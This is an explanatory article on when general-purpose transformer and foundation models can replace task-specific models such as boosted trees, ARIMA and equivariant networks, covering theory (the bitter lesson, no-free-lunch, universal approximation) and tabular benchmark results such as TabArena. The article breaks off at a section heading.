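# When to replace a task-specific model with a general-purpose sequence model

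## General sequence models and the models they might replace

A sequence model takes an ordered list of items and predicts either the next item or some property of the whole list. The dominant kind is the transformer, a neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translating between languages. Most leading models for vision, language and speech now share this design with small variations (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*). Developers also offer transformers for sales forecasts, molecules and tables of customer data.

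Those fields already have models that work. A bank that scores loan applications or a retailer that forecasts demand probably runs a task-specific model, meaning one whose form somebody chose for that kind of problem. That model is the natural baseline, the simpler or existing method that a new one must beat to be worth using.

### How a transformer turns data into predictions

A transformer works on tokens, small units that its designer defines in advance. For text, these are words or pieces of words; the original English–German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose values it learns in training. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the next step, attention, ignores order by itself.

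Attention is how each token draws information from the others. From every token's vector the model computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by the keys of all the tokens, which gives a score for each pair, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The output for that token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. For the whole list at once:

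Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. The model repeats attention through several layers. In a language model, a final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Since attention scores every pair of tokens, the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens. Much of the design work for data other than text therefore goes into deciding what should count as one token.

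Given the unfinished sentence "The customer cancelled her", a general sequence model turns each word into a token, and attention mixes information from "customer" and "cancelled" into the vector at the last position. The model might then give a high probability to "subscription" or "order" and a very low one to "seventeen". To continue the sentence, it picks a word, appends it and repeats the calculation.

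A monthly sales series needs more preparation, because sales figures can take any value and must be converted into a finite vocabulary of tokens. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to do this. If a shop sold 80, 100, 120 and 100 units in the last four months, Chronos divides each figure by their average size, 100, to get 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. It then sorts the results into about 4,100 equal bins between −15 and +15, and the bin numbers are the tokens. For this shop, each bin covers less than one unit of sales. An ordinary language model then predicts the next bin, and multiplying that bin's value by 100 converts the prediction back into units. Sampling many possible continuations gives a range of forecasts.

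Chronos does not use dates, so it cannot take into account that a figure is from December, and it cannot forecast a value above 15 times the recent average. Its successor, *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), replaces the bins with patches of consecutive values and makes each patch a token. It can also take in related series and known future events such as promotions. It outputs quantiles, such as the level that sales have a 10% chance of falling below, for many future months in one pass.

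The columns of a customer table have no natural order. Suppose a row records age 42, a monthly contract and three calls to support, and the company wants to predict whether this customer will leave. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (Gorishniy et al., 2021) introduces the FT-Transformer, which turns each column into one token. For a numerical column, the model multiplies the value by a vector learned for that column and adds a second learned vector. For a category such as "monthly", it looks up a learned vector. An extra token, which represents no column, collects information from the others through attention. The model computes the probability of leaving from that token's final vector, so it predicts a property of the whole row rather than the next item in a sequence.

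### The incumbents

Gradient-boosted trees are the usual choice for tabular data. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single columns, such as whether a customer made more than two support calls, and ends in a number. One small tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds many in turn, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their outputs. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common versions, and Gorishniy and colleagues note that they perform about equally well on most tasks. MIT Sloan Management Review's guide for managers, *When to Use GenAI Versus Predictive AI*, recommends traditional methods like these for purely tabular data, partly because they are quicker to build and tune than neural networks, the software is free, and many people know how to use it.

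ARIMA and exponential smoothing are statistical formulas for forecasting. Exponential smoothing keeps a running level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation. If the level is 100, the new month's value is 120 and the smoothing weight is 0.3, the new level is 106. Older months therefore count for less, and fuller versions track a trend and a seasonal pattern the same way. When a series has a trend, ARIMA works on the changes from one month to the next, and predicts the next change as a weighted sum of recent changes and recent forecast errors. With both methods, the forecaster fits a separate small model to each series, so a retailer with 10,000 products has 10,000 models, each fitted without data from the other products. This is a weakness when the products behave alike, but it can be a strength on short and noisy series, because a formula with so few adjustable numbers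 is less likely to fit the noise.

The established models for molecules and materials are networks with physical structure built in. A molecule's energy does not depend on its orientation, and when the molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network's arithmetic guarantees that rotating the input rotates the output to match, whatever values its weights have. Convolutional networks, long the standard for images, have a similar property for shifts, so moving an object to the left moves the network's internal response to the left as well. A plain transformer that receives atomic coordinates has no such guarantee and has to learn from examples that two orientations are the same molecule.

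All these designs have a strong inductive bias, a set of assumptions that makes a learning method prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Exponential smoothing assumes that recent months matter more than old ones. An equivariant network assumes that orientation is irrelevant. A correct assumption reduces the amount of data a model needs, because the model doesn't have to learn it, but a wrong one limits what the model can learn from any amount of data. The transformer assumes much less, so it has to learn more from the data.

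### How language and vision changed over

People expect transformers to displace these models largely because it has happened twice before. In language processing, researchers used to design separate architectures for tasks such as answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a single transformer on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens, hid most of those, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. For each new task, they added one output layer and fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on examples of that task. BERT set new records on eleven tasks and beat many of the specially designed systems. The initial training took much more computation than the fine-tuning, but once it was done, anyone with the right chip could reproduce each result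 in about an hour.

Vision followed two years later, after decades in which convolutional networks had dominated the field. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut pictures into square patches and fed these to a nearly unmodified transformer as if they were words. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. After training on up to 300 million images, their Vision Transformer matched or beat the best convolutional networks on a range of benchmarks. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that, for large-scale image classification, scalability matters more than inductive bias.

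Both changeovers depended on huge amounts of suitable data. The web supplies text and pictures, but it has no comparable stock of labelled customer tables, and developers in other fields have had to find substitutes. Chronos was trained on 28 public datasets with about 84 billion observations, plus artificial time series. The current version of TabPFN, a transformer for tables, was trained entirely on artificial tables. The results in language and vision don't show how well such substitutes work.

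### Three claims inside the word "replace"

When somebody says that a transformer can replace a task-specific model, the statement may carry any of three claims:

- (a) The same architecture, trained from scratch on the task's own data, does the job better.
- (b) A foundation model does it better, that is, a model trained once on a large, varied body of the same kind of data and then applied to many tasks.
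- (c) A general language model, of the sort behind a chatbot, does it, either by making the prediction itself or by writing the code for a specialised model.

A company that tests claim (a) trains its own model, as it would with XGBoost. The FT-Transformer is trained this way. Forecasting transformers were also trained for one task at a time before the field moved to pretrained ones, according to *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026).

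Under claim (b), the company may not need to train anything. It can give Chronos a sales history that was not in the model's training data and get a forecast. Applying a model to a new task or series without further training is called zero-shot use. A table of customers also requires labelled examples, because the model needs information about what distinguishes the customers who left. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model that takes the past customers, with their known outcomes, as input together with the new customer. Attention compares the new row with the old ones, and the predicted probabilities are in effect a vote among past outcomes, weighted towards the customers that the model scores as most similar. Predicting from labelled examples in the input, without changing the model's weights, is called in-context learning. It removes the training run but increases the computation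 needed for each prediction. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that the model has to process the whole set of examples to make a prediction, and that the computation grows with the square of the number of rows, although storing intermediate results can avoid some of the repetition.

Evidence for one claim does not carry over to another, as the Vision Transformer paper shows. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained the model on ImageNet alone, which has 1.3 million labelled pictures. Without strong measures against overfitting, its accuracy was a few percentage points below that of convolutional networks of similar size. When pretrained on about 300 million pictures, the same architecture beat a large convolutional network trained on the same pictures. A reader who knew only the ImageNet result would have rejected the architecture, while one who knew only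 the larger result might have trained a transformer from scratch on a million company photographs and ended up with a worse model than the old one. The experiment supports claim (b) for images and, at the scale of ImageNet, counts against claim (a).

"Better" also needs a careful definition. In the large comparison, one version of the Vision Transformer was slightly more accurate on ImageNet (87.8% against 87.5%) and took about a fourteenth of the computing time to pretrain. The saving in computing time may matter more to a buyer than the gain in accuracy. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, separates eight senses of replacement, and a model can achieve one without the others. They include equal accuracy, equal accuracy from as few examples, equal computing requirements and equal robustness to unfamiliar data.

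Non-specialists are most likely to have claim (c) in mind, and it covers two different arrangements. In one, the language model itself makes the prediction. MIT Sloan Management Review gives the example of a review complaining that the curved back of an office chair leaves too little room to sit comfortably. A language model with no training on reviews answers yes when asked whether this review contains an idea for improving the product. The task suits it because both the input and the label are everyday language. But Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, found that simple classical methods beat Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, at predicting from small tables of numbers when it had no tools or code. TabPFN also reads labelled rows and answers without retraining, but it was pretrained on different data from a language model,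 so its successes don't show that a chatbot can do the same.

In the other arrangement, the language model acts as the data scientist. It writes code, runs it, examines the result and revises, which *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) calls agentic machine learning engineering. The language model can fail before any modelling starts. Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *TopBench* that current models often treat a question that calls for a prediction as a request to look something up. When the language model succeeds, the program it produces may well call XGBoost, in which case boosted trees still make every prediction. Rezaee calls this arrangement orchestration and distinguishes it from replacement. The company has changed who builds the model but has not settled the choice between boosted trees and a transformer.

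## Arguments for and against one architecture for every problem

People who expect other fields to follow language and vision in adopting one general architecture rely partly on the history of AI and partly on mathematics. The best-known objections are also mathematical, and people often think they prove more than they do.

### The bitter lesson

The historical argument comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation had been the most effective by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing budget were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a slightly longer time than a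 typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on expert knowledge. Sutton includes symmetries among the things designers should stop building in, which directly challenges the use of equivariant networks for molecules.

Later research gives the lesson some support. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* describes a review of twenty years of papers from a computer-vision conference, which found that progress there had followed the lesson closely. It also describes a reinforcement learning study in which general techniques for stabilising training beat improvements designed for that field. But data is plentiful in both fields, and in reinforcement learning a simulator can keep producing more with additional computing power. A lender with 8,000 past loans can't get more loan records that way, so the lesson helps the lender only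 if data from elsewhere can stand in for the missing loans.

Sutton's argument for general methods also supports some of the transformer's rivals. Gradient-boosted trees are a general method too, because they have no built-in knowledge of loans or customers and work on any table. The argument counts more heavily against ARIMA and exponential smoothing, whose formulas contain a statistician's assumptions about how a series behaves.

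### What a transformer can represent and what it can learn

Supporters of a single architecture can also cite *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019), which proves that transformers can approximate any continuous function that turns one list of vectors into another of the same length, provided the inputs stay within fixed bounds. "Continuous" means that a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. For any error tolerance, there is a transformer whose average error over the range of inputs stays below it. The transformer needs position vectors, because without them shuffling the input can only shuffle the output in the same way. Its layers can be very small, but there is no limit on how many it may need.

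The proof builds the transformer as a giant lookup table. Yun and colleagues cut the range of inputs into small cubes. Some layers round each input to the corner of its cube. Attention layers then compute numbers that identify the whole list, and the last layers convert those numbers into the right output for that cube. The number of layers grows in proportion to

n × (1/δ)^(dn)

where n is the number of tokens, d the length of each token's vector and δ the width of a cube. For twelve monthly sales figures, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and cut into tenths, this is on the order of 12 trillion layers. The base version of BERT has 12. If the function is continuous but has no further regularity, no construction can avoid this exponential growth.

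The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The proof assumes the function is already known and sets the output for each cube of inputs, whereas training must infer the function from examples. A retailer with 10,000 products and ten years of sales has about a million twelve-month windows, but there are a trillion cubes. Almost every cube therefore contains no data, and the model's inductive bias determines its output there.

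Other models are universal approximators too. *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) recounts similar proofs for plain networks with a single hidden layer and for convolutional networks. A large enough decision tree is also a universal approximator, because its splits can cut the inputs into the same cubes and store a value in each. The theorem answers the possible objection that no transformer, however large, can approximate some continuous patterns, but it gives no reason to prefer transformers to these other models.

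### The no-free-lunch theorem

The most common argument against a universal learner concerns exactly those empty cubes. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learning algorithms by their errors on inputs outside the training data. In the simplest version, there is a finite number of possible inputs, each input has one of two labels, and a prediction is either right or wrong. Take every possible way of labelling the inputs and give each the same weight. Then, for every learning algorithm A and every training set that leaves some inputs out,

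average error of A on the unseen inputs = 1/2

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, show why with three yes-or-no features of a bowl of oatmeal, and the same case works for customers. Suppose a company records whether each customer has a monthly contract, has called support and pays by card. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of customer. If all customers of one kind behave alike, either leaving or staying, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labelings, and one of them is true. The company has seen six of the eight kinds, and all six stayed. This rules out 252 labelings and leaves four:

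| Remaining labeling | Seventh kind | Eighth kind | Errors if the model predicts that both stay | Errors if it predicts that both leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays | stays | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | stays | leaves | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | leaves | stays | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | leaves | leaves | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | | 1 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |

A model that predicts that one of the two remaining kinds will stay and the other will leave also averages one error out of two. The same is true for each of the 64 ways the first six kinds could have behaved, so every algorithm's average error rate on the remaining two kinds, over all 256 labelings, is one half, even if the algorithm is trained on six loyal kinds of customer and predicts that the other two will leave.

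The result depends on the error measure. Wolpert points out that with squared error, some algorithms are better than others even when nothing is known about the problem. If the labels are 0 and 1, a model that always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while a model that predicts only 0 or 1 averages 0.5.

The theorem does not by itself support designing a model for each problem, though people cite it for that purpose, because the average for a specially designed model is also one half. It would also make testing pointless. Wolpert considered a scientist who compares several algorithms by cross-validation (testing each on data held out from its training) and picks the one that did worst. On the uniform average, this scientist does as well as a colleague who picks the best.

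The standard reply is that real problems are not a uniform draw from all conceivable ones. If they were, the behaviour of six kinds of customer would carry no information about the other two, and learning would be impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified the uniform assumption. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies advocating a uniform distribution and replies that showing the real world is non-uniform doesn't establish which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well to the extent that its assumptions match the problems it is applied to, and its supporters have to argue for that match.

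Sterkenburg and Grünwald note a weaker theorem that holds regardless of the dispute. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly while another algorithm does well, so no learner can be the best at everything. But the problems on which a transformer fails may be ones that no company has. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes performance as a curve over all possible problems, with the same area under the curve for every classifier, general-purpose or not. A general-purpose model that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on others, but its users lose nothing if those other problems have labels that look random.

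### A shared preference for simple patterns

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues try to show that neural networks have the match between algorithm and problem that Wolpert calls for. They argue that data from very different fields tend to be simple in the same sense, and that neural networks are biased toward patterns of that kind.

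Goldblum and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses usually has to list them. Fewer than one in 500 random strings of bits have a description that is ten or more bits shorter than the string. Real labels, by contrast, can be compressed if a model predicts them better than chance, because with enough data the model and the corrections to its predictions take less space than the labels themselves. Goldblum and colleagues did this for tables from several fields and saved a lot of space on most of them.

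Researchers tested whether neural networks are biased towards simple patterns even on data they weren't designed for. They turned table rows into pictures, with one pixel per column, and gave these to a small convolutional network. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special connection, so the network's built-in assumptions about images didn't apply, but it still predicted well on tables about subjects such as clicks and flight delays. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was also biased towards simplicity. The probability it gave a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula behind it. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for example, has the short formula (2 + i) × i, counting i from zero. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights generated repetitive sequences much more often than would be expected by chance.

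This argument answers the no-free-lunch theorem well, but it is a weaker case for the transformer in particular, because boosted trees and exponential smoothing also favour simple patterns. In the experiment with tables, Goldblum and colleagues compared the convolutional network's error with a theoretical bound, whereas a company would want it compared with the error of boosted trees. A preference for simplicity may also be wrong for a given problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that a learning method can be justified relative to its assumptions, but that no set of assumptions is justified for all problems. Teney and colleagues likewise describe a preference for simplicity as good on average but possibly poor for a particular dataset.

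Goldblum and colleagues also argue that one learner can serve both small and large datasets. They took GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network that does well on small image collections and poorly on ImageNet, and a Vision Transformer with the opposite strengths. After training both, they combined the outputs using an adjustable weight and penalised any shift away from GoogLeNet. The combination did well on both small and large collections. But it contains a specialised model and relies on that model when data are scarce. A company that keeps its boosted trees unless a transformer beats them on held-out cases is doing nearly the same thing.

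By one calculation, choosing the model with the lowest error on held-out cases carries little statistical risk. If someone used 20,000 held-out cases to pick the best of 100 million models, there would be a more than 99% chance that the winner's true error was less than 3.4 percentage points above its measured error. The calculation assumes that future cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. When this is true, a comparison on the company's own data is a better basis for choosing a model than any general argument about architectures.

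Goldblum and colleagues concede that transformers also have limits. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out many simple algorithms. A chatbot can partly get around this by writing out intermediate steps, but a transformer that scores a loan application in one pass can't.

### The best possible model for one task

In *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (October 2026), McDermott, Pollet and colleagues give an argument for specialised models that doesn't assume which problems are typical. They define a foundation model as a procedure that takes an input and a task and returns probabilities for the possible answers. The best it can do is return the true probabilities. A single-task model could in principle return those too, so without any limits the two kinds of model can do equally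 well.

Now add a limit, such as a maximum number of parameters. Call the set of models that qualify for the single task F′, and the set of models that qualify as foundation models F. A foundation model that someone wants to use for the single task has to be in both sets. Since the overlap of F and F′ lies inside F′,

lowest error in F′ ≤ lowest error in the overlap of F and F′

A foundation model has to meet extra requirements, such as acceptable accuracy on other tasks, and extra requirements can't improve the best achievable score on the target task. McDermott and colleagues call this result trivial and state it to dispel the idea that foundation models are better at their optimum. They conclude that any advantage must come from something else, such as easier learning, more flexibility or extra capacity.

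The argument is valid, but it compares the best possible models of a given size, and a company has to train its model on limited data. Suppose a hospital wants to predict readmissions, and the best single-task model of a certain size would be wrong in 10% of cases. The best foundation model of that size would be wrong in 11%, because it divides its capacity among many tasks. If the hospital has only 500 records, the single-task model it trains might be wrong in 18% of cases, 8 points above its best rate. The foundation model might be wrong in 14%, only 3 points above its best rate, because it has already learned from other hospitals and other outcomes how illnesses tend to develop. With five million records, both models might nearly reach their best rates, and the single-task model would be more accurate by about a point.

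The argument is stronger when the task has more data of its own, and weaker when the other tasks have much in common with it. The assumption that both models have the same limit on capacity is also often unrealistic, because a hospital can download a foundation model far larger than any it could train.

McDermott and colleagues identify another drawback of generality, which is that the user has to tell the model what the task is. If a hospital asks for "readmission" without saying whether it means within 7 days or within 30, even a perfect model can't determine whether a patient who comes back on day 20 should count. For TabPFN, the labelled examples in the input also define the task, so a small set of them can leave the task uncertain.

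### Transformers redesigned for single tasks

Teney and colleagues studied the same question experimentally by adapting transformers to individual tasks and measuring how much each adaptation improved performance on its own task and reduced it on others. They started with a standard GPT-2-type transformer and changed only its main nonlinearities, the curved functions that let the network compute more than weighted sums. Attention uses softmax, and the layers that process each token separately use GeLU, which passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. Teney and colleagues replaced both with splines, chains of straight segments that training can bend into almost any shape.

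The researchers first trained the network's weights on most of the training data and the splines on a held-out part, for example 20%. Several networks with different random starting weights (eight for most of the small tasks) shared the same splines. Both measures kept the splines from fitting the quirks of one network. The researchers then froze the splines, threw away the weights and trained a new network from scratch, on either the same task or a different one. An improvement on the same task means the splines carry a better inductive bias for it, while an improvement on a different task means the two tasks need similar biases.

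The first group of tasks was eight small exercises in following exact procedures, including adding four-digit numbers, finding an item in a list, checking whether parentheses balance and working out nested sums. On addition and nested sums, the redesigned networks learned two to three times faster than the standard transformer. On some tasks, the standard transformer's results had depended heavily on its random starting weights, and the redesign removed that problem. On nested sums, the standard transformer fitted its training examples perfectly but made mistakes on new ones that the redesigned networks largely avoided. Both kinds of network could represent the training answers, so the difference came from the redesigned networks' bias toward the right rule.

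Copying a list proved harder. The standard transformer, trained on lists of two to ten items, failed completely on longer ones. Alibi, an existing method of encoding positions, helped somewhat, and adding the new splines helped more, but neither solved the problem. The splines also had an advantage because the first stage had trained them on lists of up to 15 items.

These gains rarely carried over to other tasks. Splines from addition helped with addition in reversed digits, which is nearly the same task, but few other pairs of tasks benefited. On these tasks, a design that fit one problem better usually fit others worse, and many of the borrowed designs did worse than the standard transformer.

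The results were different for text and computer code. On a collection of children's stories, the redesign raised the share of correctly predicted tokens from 63.7% to 64.3% in one small model. Gains were also slight on Shakespeare and Wikipedia, and somewhat larger on Java and Python code. Nearly all the benefit came from replacing GeLU, while replacing softmax brought little or nothing. The designs transferred well between these datasets. In a larger test on web text, a spline from a two-layer model still helped in models with up to twelve layers and 162 million parameters.

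Teney and colleagues say the results challenge the idea that a single architecture can be optimal for a vast range of tasks. The evidence for this is strong for exact procedures, but for text and code, the standard transformer was already close to the best design their method could find. The experiment also gives some support to Sutton, because a general method found the new curves by using more computation, without an expert drawing them. Sutton's preference for general methods is therefore compatible with a different architecture for each task.

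How far this applies to business problems is uncertain. A few lines of code can add numbers or copy a list without error, so nobody needs a neural network for either. Researchers use such tasks because they need little compute and expose the standard transformer's weaknesses. Customer records and sales figures are noisy, so a model's success on them may depend less on finding an exact rule. The networks for the small tasks had only two layers, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that differences between architectures may vanish with more data. On text, the advantage was already shrinking as training went on. The researchers also optimised each design for one dataset at a time, so a design tuned on several tasks together might keep more of the gains. Every network in the experiment was a transformer variant, so the results include no comparison with boosted trees or ARIMA.

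### Shared tools and the hardware lottery

The same experiments show how a slightly better design may never catch on if nobody does the extra work to make it run fast on existing hardware. In the twelve-layer model of web text, the spline reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 3.72 to 3.68. But training took almost 23 hours on the researchers' laptop graphics chip, compared with less than 8 for a standard network with ReLU, a simpler relative of GeLU. The chip runs ReLU very efficiently but is poorly suited to the spline. Teney and colleagues then approximated the spline with a polynomial, which kept most of the gain and cut the time to about 8 hours.

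*The Hardware Lottery* (Sara Hooker, 2021) describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Transformers consist largely of matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very fast. Their success has led companies to design chips and software around them, which further lowers the cost of new transformers relative to unfamiliar designs.

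The transformer's wide use benefits a company, whatever the reason for it. An improvement in chips or software for chatbots can also speed up a forecasting transformer, engineers who know one can work on the other, and a company with fewer kinds of model has less to maintain. But if the transformer is popular because of these benefits, its popularity is weak evidence that its assumptions suit the company's data. Boosted trees have the same practical strengths for tabular data, and they don't need a graphics chip. For a company whose data are mostly tables, shared tools may therefore be a reason to keep the model it already has.

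## Tables: pretrained transformers against boosted trees

In 2022, boosted trees still had a clear lead over neural networks on tables. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux trained tree ensembles and neural networks, including the FT-Transformer, on 45 tables of around 10,000 rows (*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, 2022). The trees predicted better, and more tuning of the networks didn't close the gap.

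They attribute the trees' lead to the patterns that tables contain. Loan defaults, for example, may jump once a borrower's debts pass a certain share of income. A tree can split exactly there, but a neural network tends to smooth the jump out. Tables also tend to have useless columns, which mislead plain networks but which trees mostly ignore. Each column usually means something by itself, which suits a tree because it tests one column at a time. When the researchers mixed the columns together mathematically, the trees lost their lead. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *TabFM* that a tree depends only on the order of the values in a column, so it makes no difference whether incomes are in euros or logarithms of euros.

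Each of these networks learned from a single table, so the 2022 study tested claim (a), which concerns the same architecture trained from scratch on the task's own data. Such networks have improved since. RealMLP, a plain network with carefully chosen default settings, now rates slightly above tuned trees on the main public rankings, but it isn't a transformer. The models that have overtaken both RealMLP and tuned trees are foundation models, which fall under claim (b).

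### How TabPFN learns from artificial tables

The first TabPFN, published in 2023, could take 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The current one accepts a million rows. All versions depend on a prior, which here means a program that generates random tables. Among the most detailed descriptions of such a program is the one by Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, a rival model that works the same way. For each artificial table, their generator goes through six steps:

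1. It draws the number of rows and columns and decides which columns hold numbers and which hold categories.
2. It draws a random causal graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop, and assigns each column and the target to a point. Some points get no column and stay hidden.
3. For every row, it puts random numbers in at the starting points and passes them along the arrows. Each later point combines what it receives using a random function, such as a small neural network or a set of decision trees.
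4. It reads the columns and the target off their points, adding noise to some and turning others into categories.
5. It makes the table messier. About a quarter of the tables get missing values, for example, and some get groups of correlated columns like the items of a questionnaire.
6. It throws the table away if a small set of trees can't predict the target reliably better than a guess at the average.

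In a real customer table, a hidden variable might be dissatisfaction, which raises both the number of support calls and the chance that the customer leaves. The generator produces many tables with this structure, although it contains no information about customers.

During training, the transformer receives an artificial table with target values missing from some rows. It predicts those values from the complete rows, then adjusts its weights to make the correct values more probable. Each table is new, so memorising earlier ones doesn't help. The largest Kumo Tabular classifier trained on about 138 million tables.

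The result approximates a calculation that statisticians have long wanted to do and rarely can. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on another rival, gives it as

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Here D is the set of labelled rows, x a new row, y its unknown label, and φ one process that could have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all possible processes, weighting each process by its probability given the labelled rows. Suppose there were only two. Under process A, a customer who called three times leaves with probability 0.8. Under process B, calls don't matter and the probability is 0.2. If the labelled rows make A three times as probable as B, the right prediction is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. With a realistic prior, nobody can compute the sum. But predicting this average minimizes the expected training loss, so the network learns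 to output something close to it without working through the processes one by one.

The model's weights stay fixed when a company supplies a real table. In current designs, attention within columns and within rows first compresses each row into one vector. A second transformer then compares the new rows with the labelled ones and returns the predictions, all in one pass.

An FT-Transformer that a lender trains on 8,000 past loans starts from random weights, so it has to learn everything from those loans. TabPFN has already learned from the artificial tables how columns tend to relate to a target, and it uses the 8,000 loans only to infer which relations hold in this case. Its inductive bias comes largely from the generator of those tables, so designers can address the weaknesses found in 2022 by changing the generator. If some of the random functions are decision trees, the model learns to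 fit abrupt changes in the target, and if some targets depend on only a few columns, it learns to ignore useless ones.

The model does well on a real table only to the extent that the table resembles the artificial ones it was trained on. The filter in step 6 may be a weak point. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), whose model uses a similar filter, warns that it removes tables with a weak signal and a lot of noise, and many real tables are like this.

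### TabArena: 51 tables with random splits

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public ranking that its maintainers update as new models appear. It covers 51 real datasets of 748 to 150,000 rows, 38 for classification and 13 for regression (predicting a number). At launch, Erickson and colleagues still considered boosted trees strong contenders.

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Two models play a game whenever they make predictions for the same held-out rows, and the one with the lower error wins. As *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the difference between two ratings stands for the expected probability that one model beats the other. On the usual scale,

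probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

TabArena fixes the rating of a random forest, an older kind of tree ensemble, at 1,000. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points above wins about 91% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues reproduced the full ranking in October 2026, along with the ranking from BeyondArena, a newer and harder benchmark. "Tuned" here means the testers tried many settings for each dataset and combined several of the resulting models. The foundation models ran with their default settings.

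| Model | Type | TabArena Elo | BeyondArena Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular, large version (NVIDIA) | Foundation model | 1,957 | 1,429 |
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,948 | 1,289 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (Prior Labs) | Foundation model | 1,859 | 1,377 |
| TabFM (Google) | Foundation model | 1,781 | 1,274 |
| RealMLP, tuned | Network trained per table | 1,476 | 1,225 |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,150 |
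| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,113 |

The two columns use different reference models, so scores can be compared only within a column. On TabArena, Kumo Tabular leads LightGBM, the best of the tuned trees, by 547 points, which corresponds to winning about 96% of the time. The order at the top is much less certain. Qu and colleagues give Kumo Tabular a 95% interval from 1,862 to 2,124, which contains LimiX-2's entire interval, and the two win about equally often against each other. New models also keep appearing. *Seldon TFM family* reports that the ranking had 109 entries on 16 November, with Neuralk-AI's own Seldon in fourth place.

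Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so a company also needs to know the size of the gain. TabArena's other measure, improvability, is the share of a model's error that would disappear by switching to the best model for each dataset. It is 17.1% for tuned LightGBM and 4.4% for Kumo Tabular, which very roughly means that Kumo Tabular's error is 13% lower. If LightGBM is used to predict which customers will leave, and 80% of the time it scores a random customer who left above a random customer who stayed, a 13% cut in error would raise that to about 82.6%. Averages like this can exaggerate the gain, because a tiny absolute improvement is a large proportional one on a dataset that models already predict almost perfectly. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) identifies two such datasets in TabArena.

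Pretrained models can help even when data are not scarce. TabPFN-3.5 leads the best tuned trees by 424 points on TabArena's 36 tables with up to 10,000 training rows, and by 693 on the 15 tables with 10,000 to 100,000. The gap in improvability is around nine percentage points in both groups, so the advantage is more consistent on the larger tables but about the same size.

The ratings also depend on the artificial tables used for training, especially for regression. Cheng and colleagues took TabICLv2, an earlier foundation model, left its architecture unchanged and trained it on tables from an improved generator. Its rating rose by 228 points on regression and 12 on classification. Changes to the architecture then added 108 points on regression and 64 on classification.

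### BeyondArena: new groups, later dates and large tables

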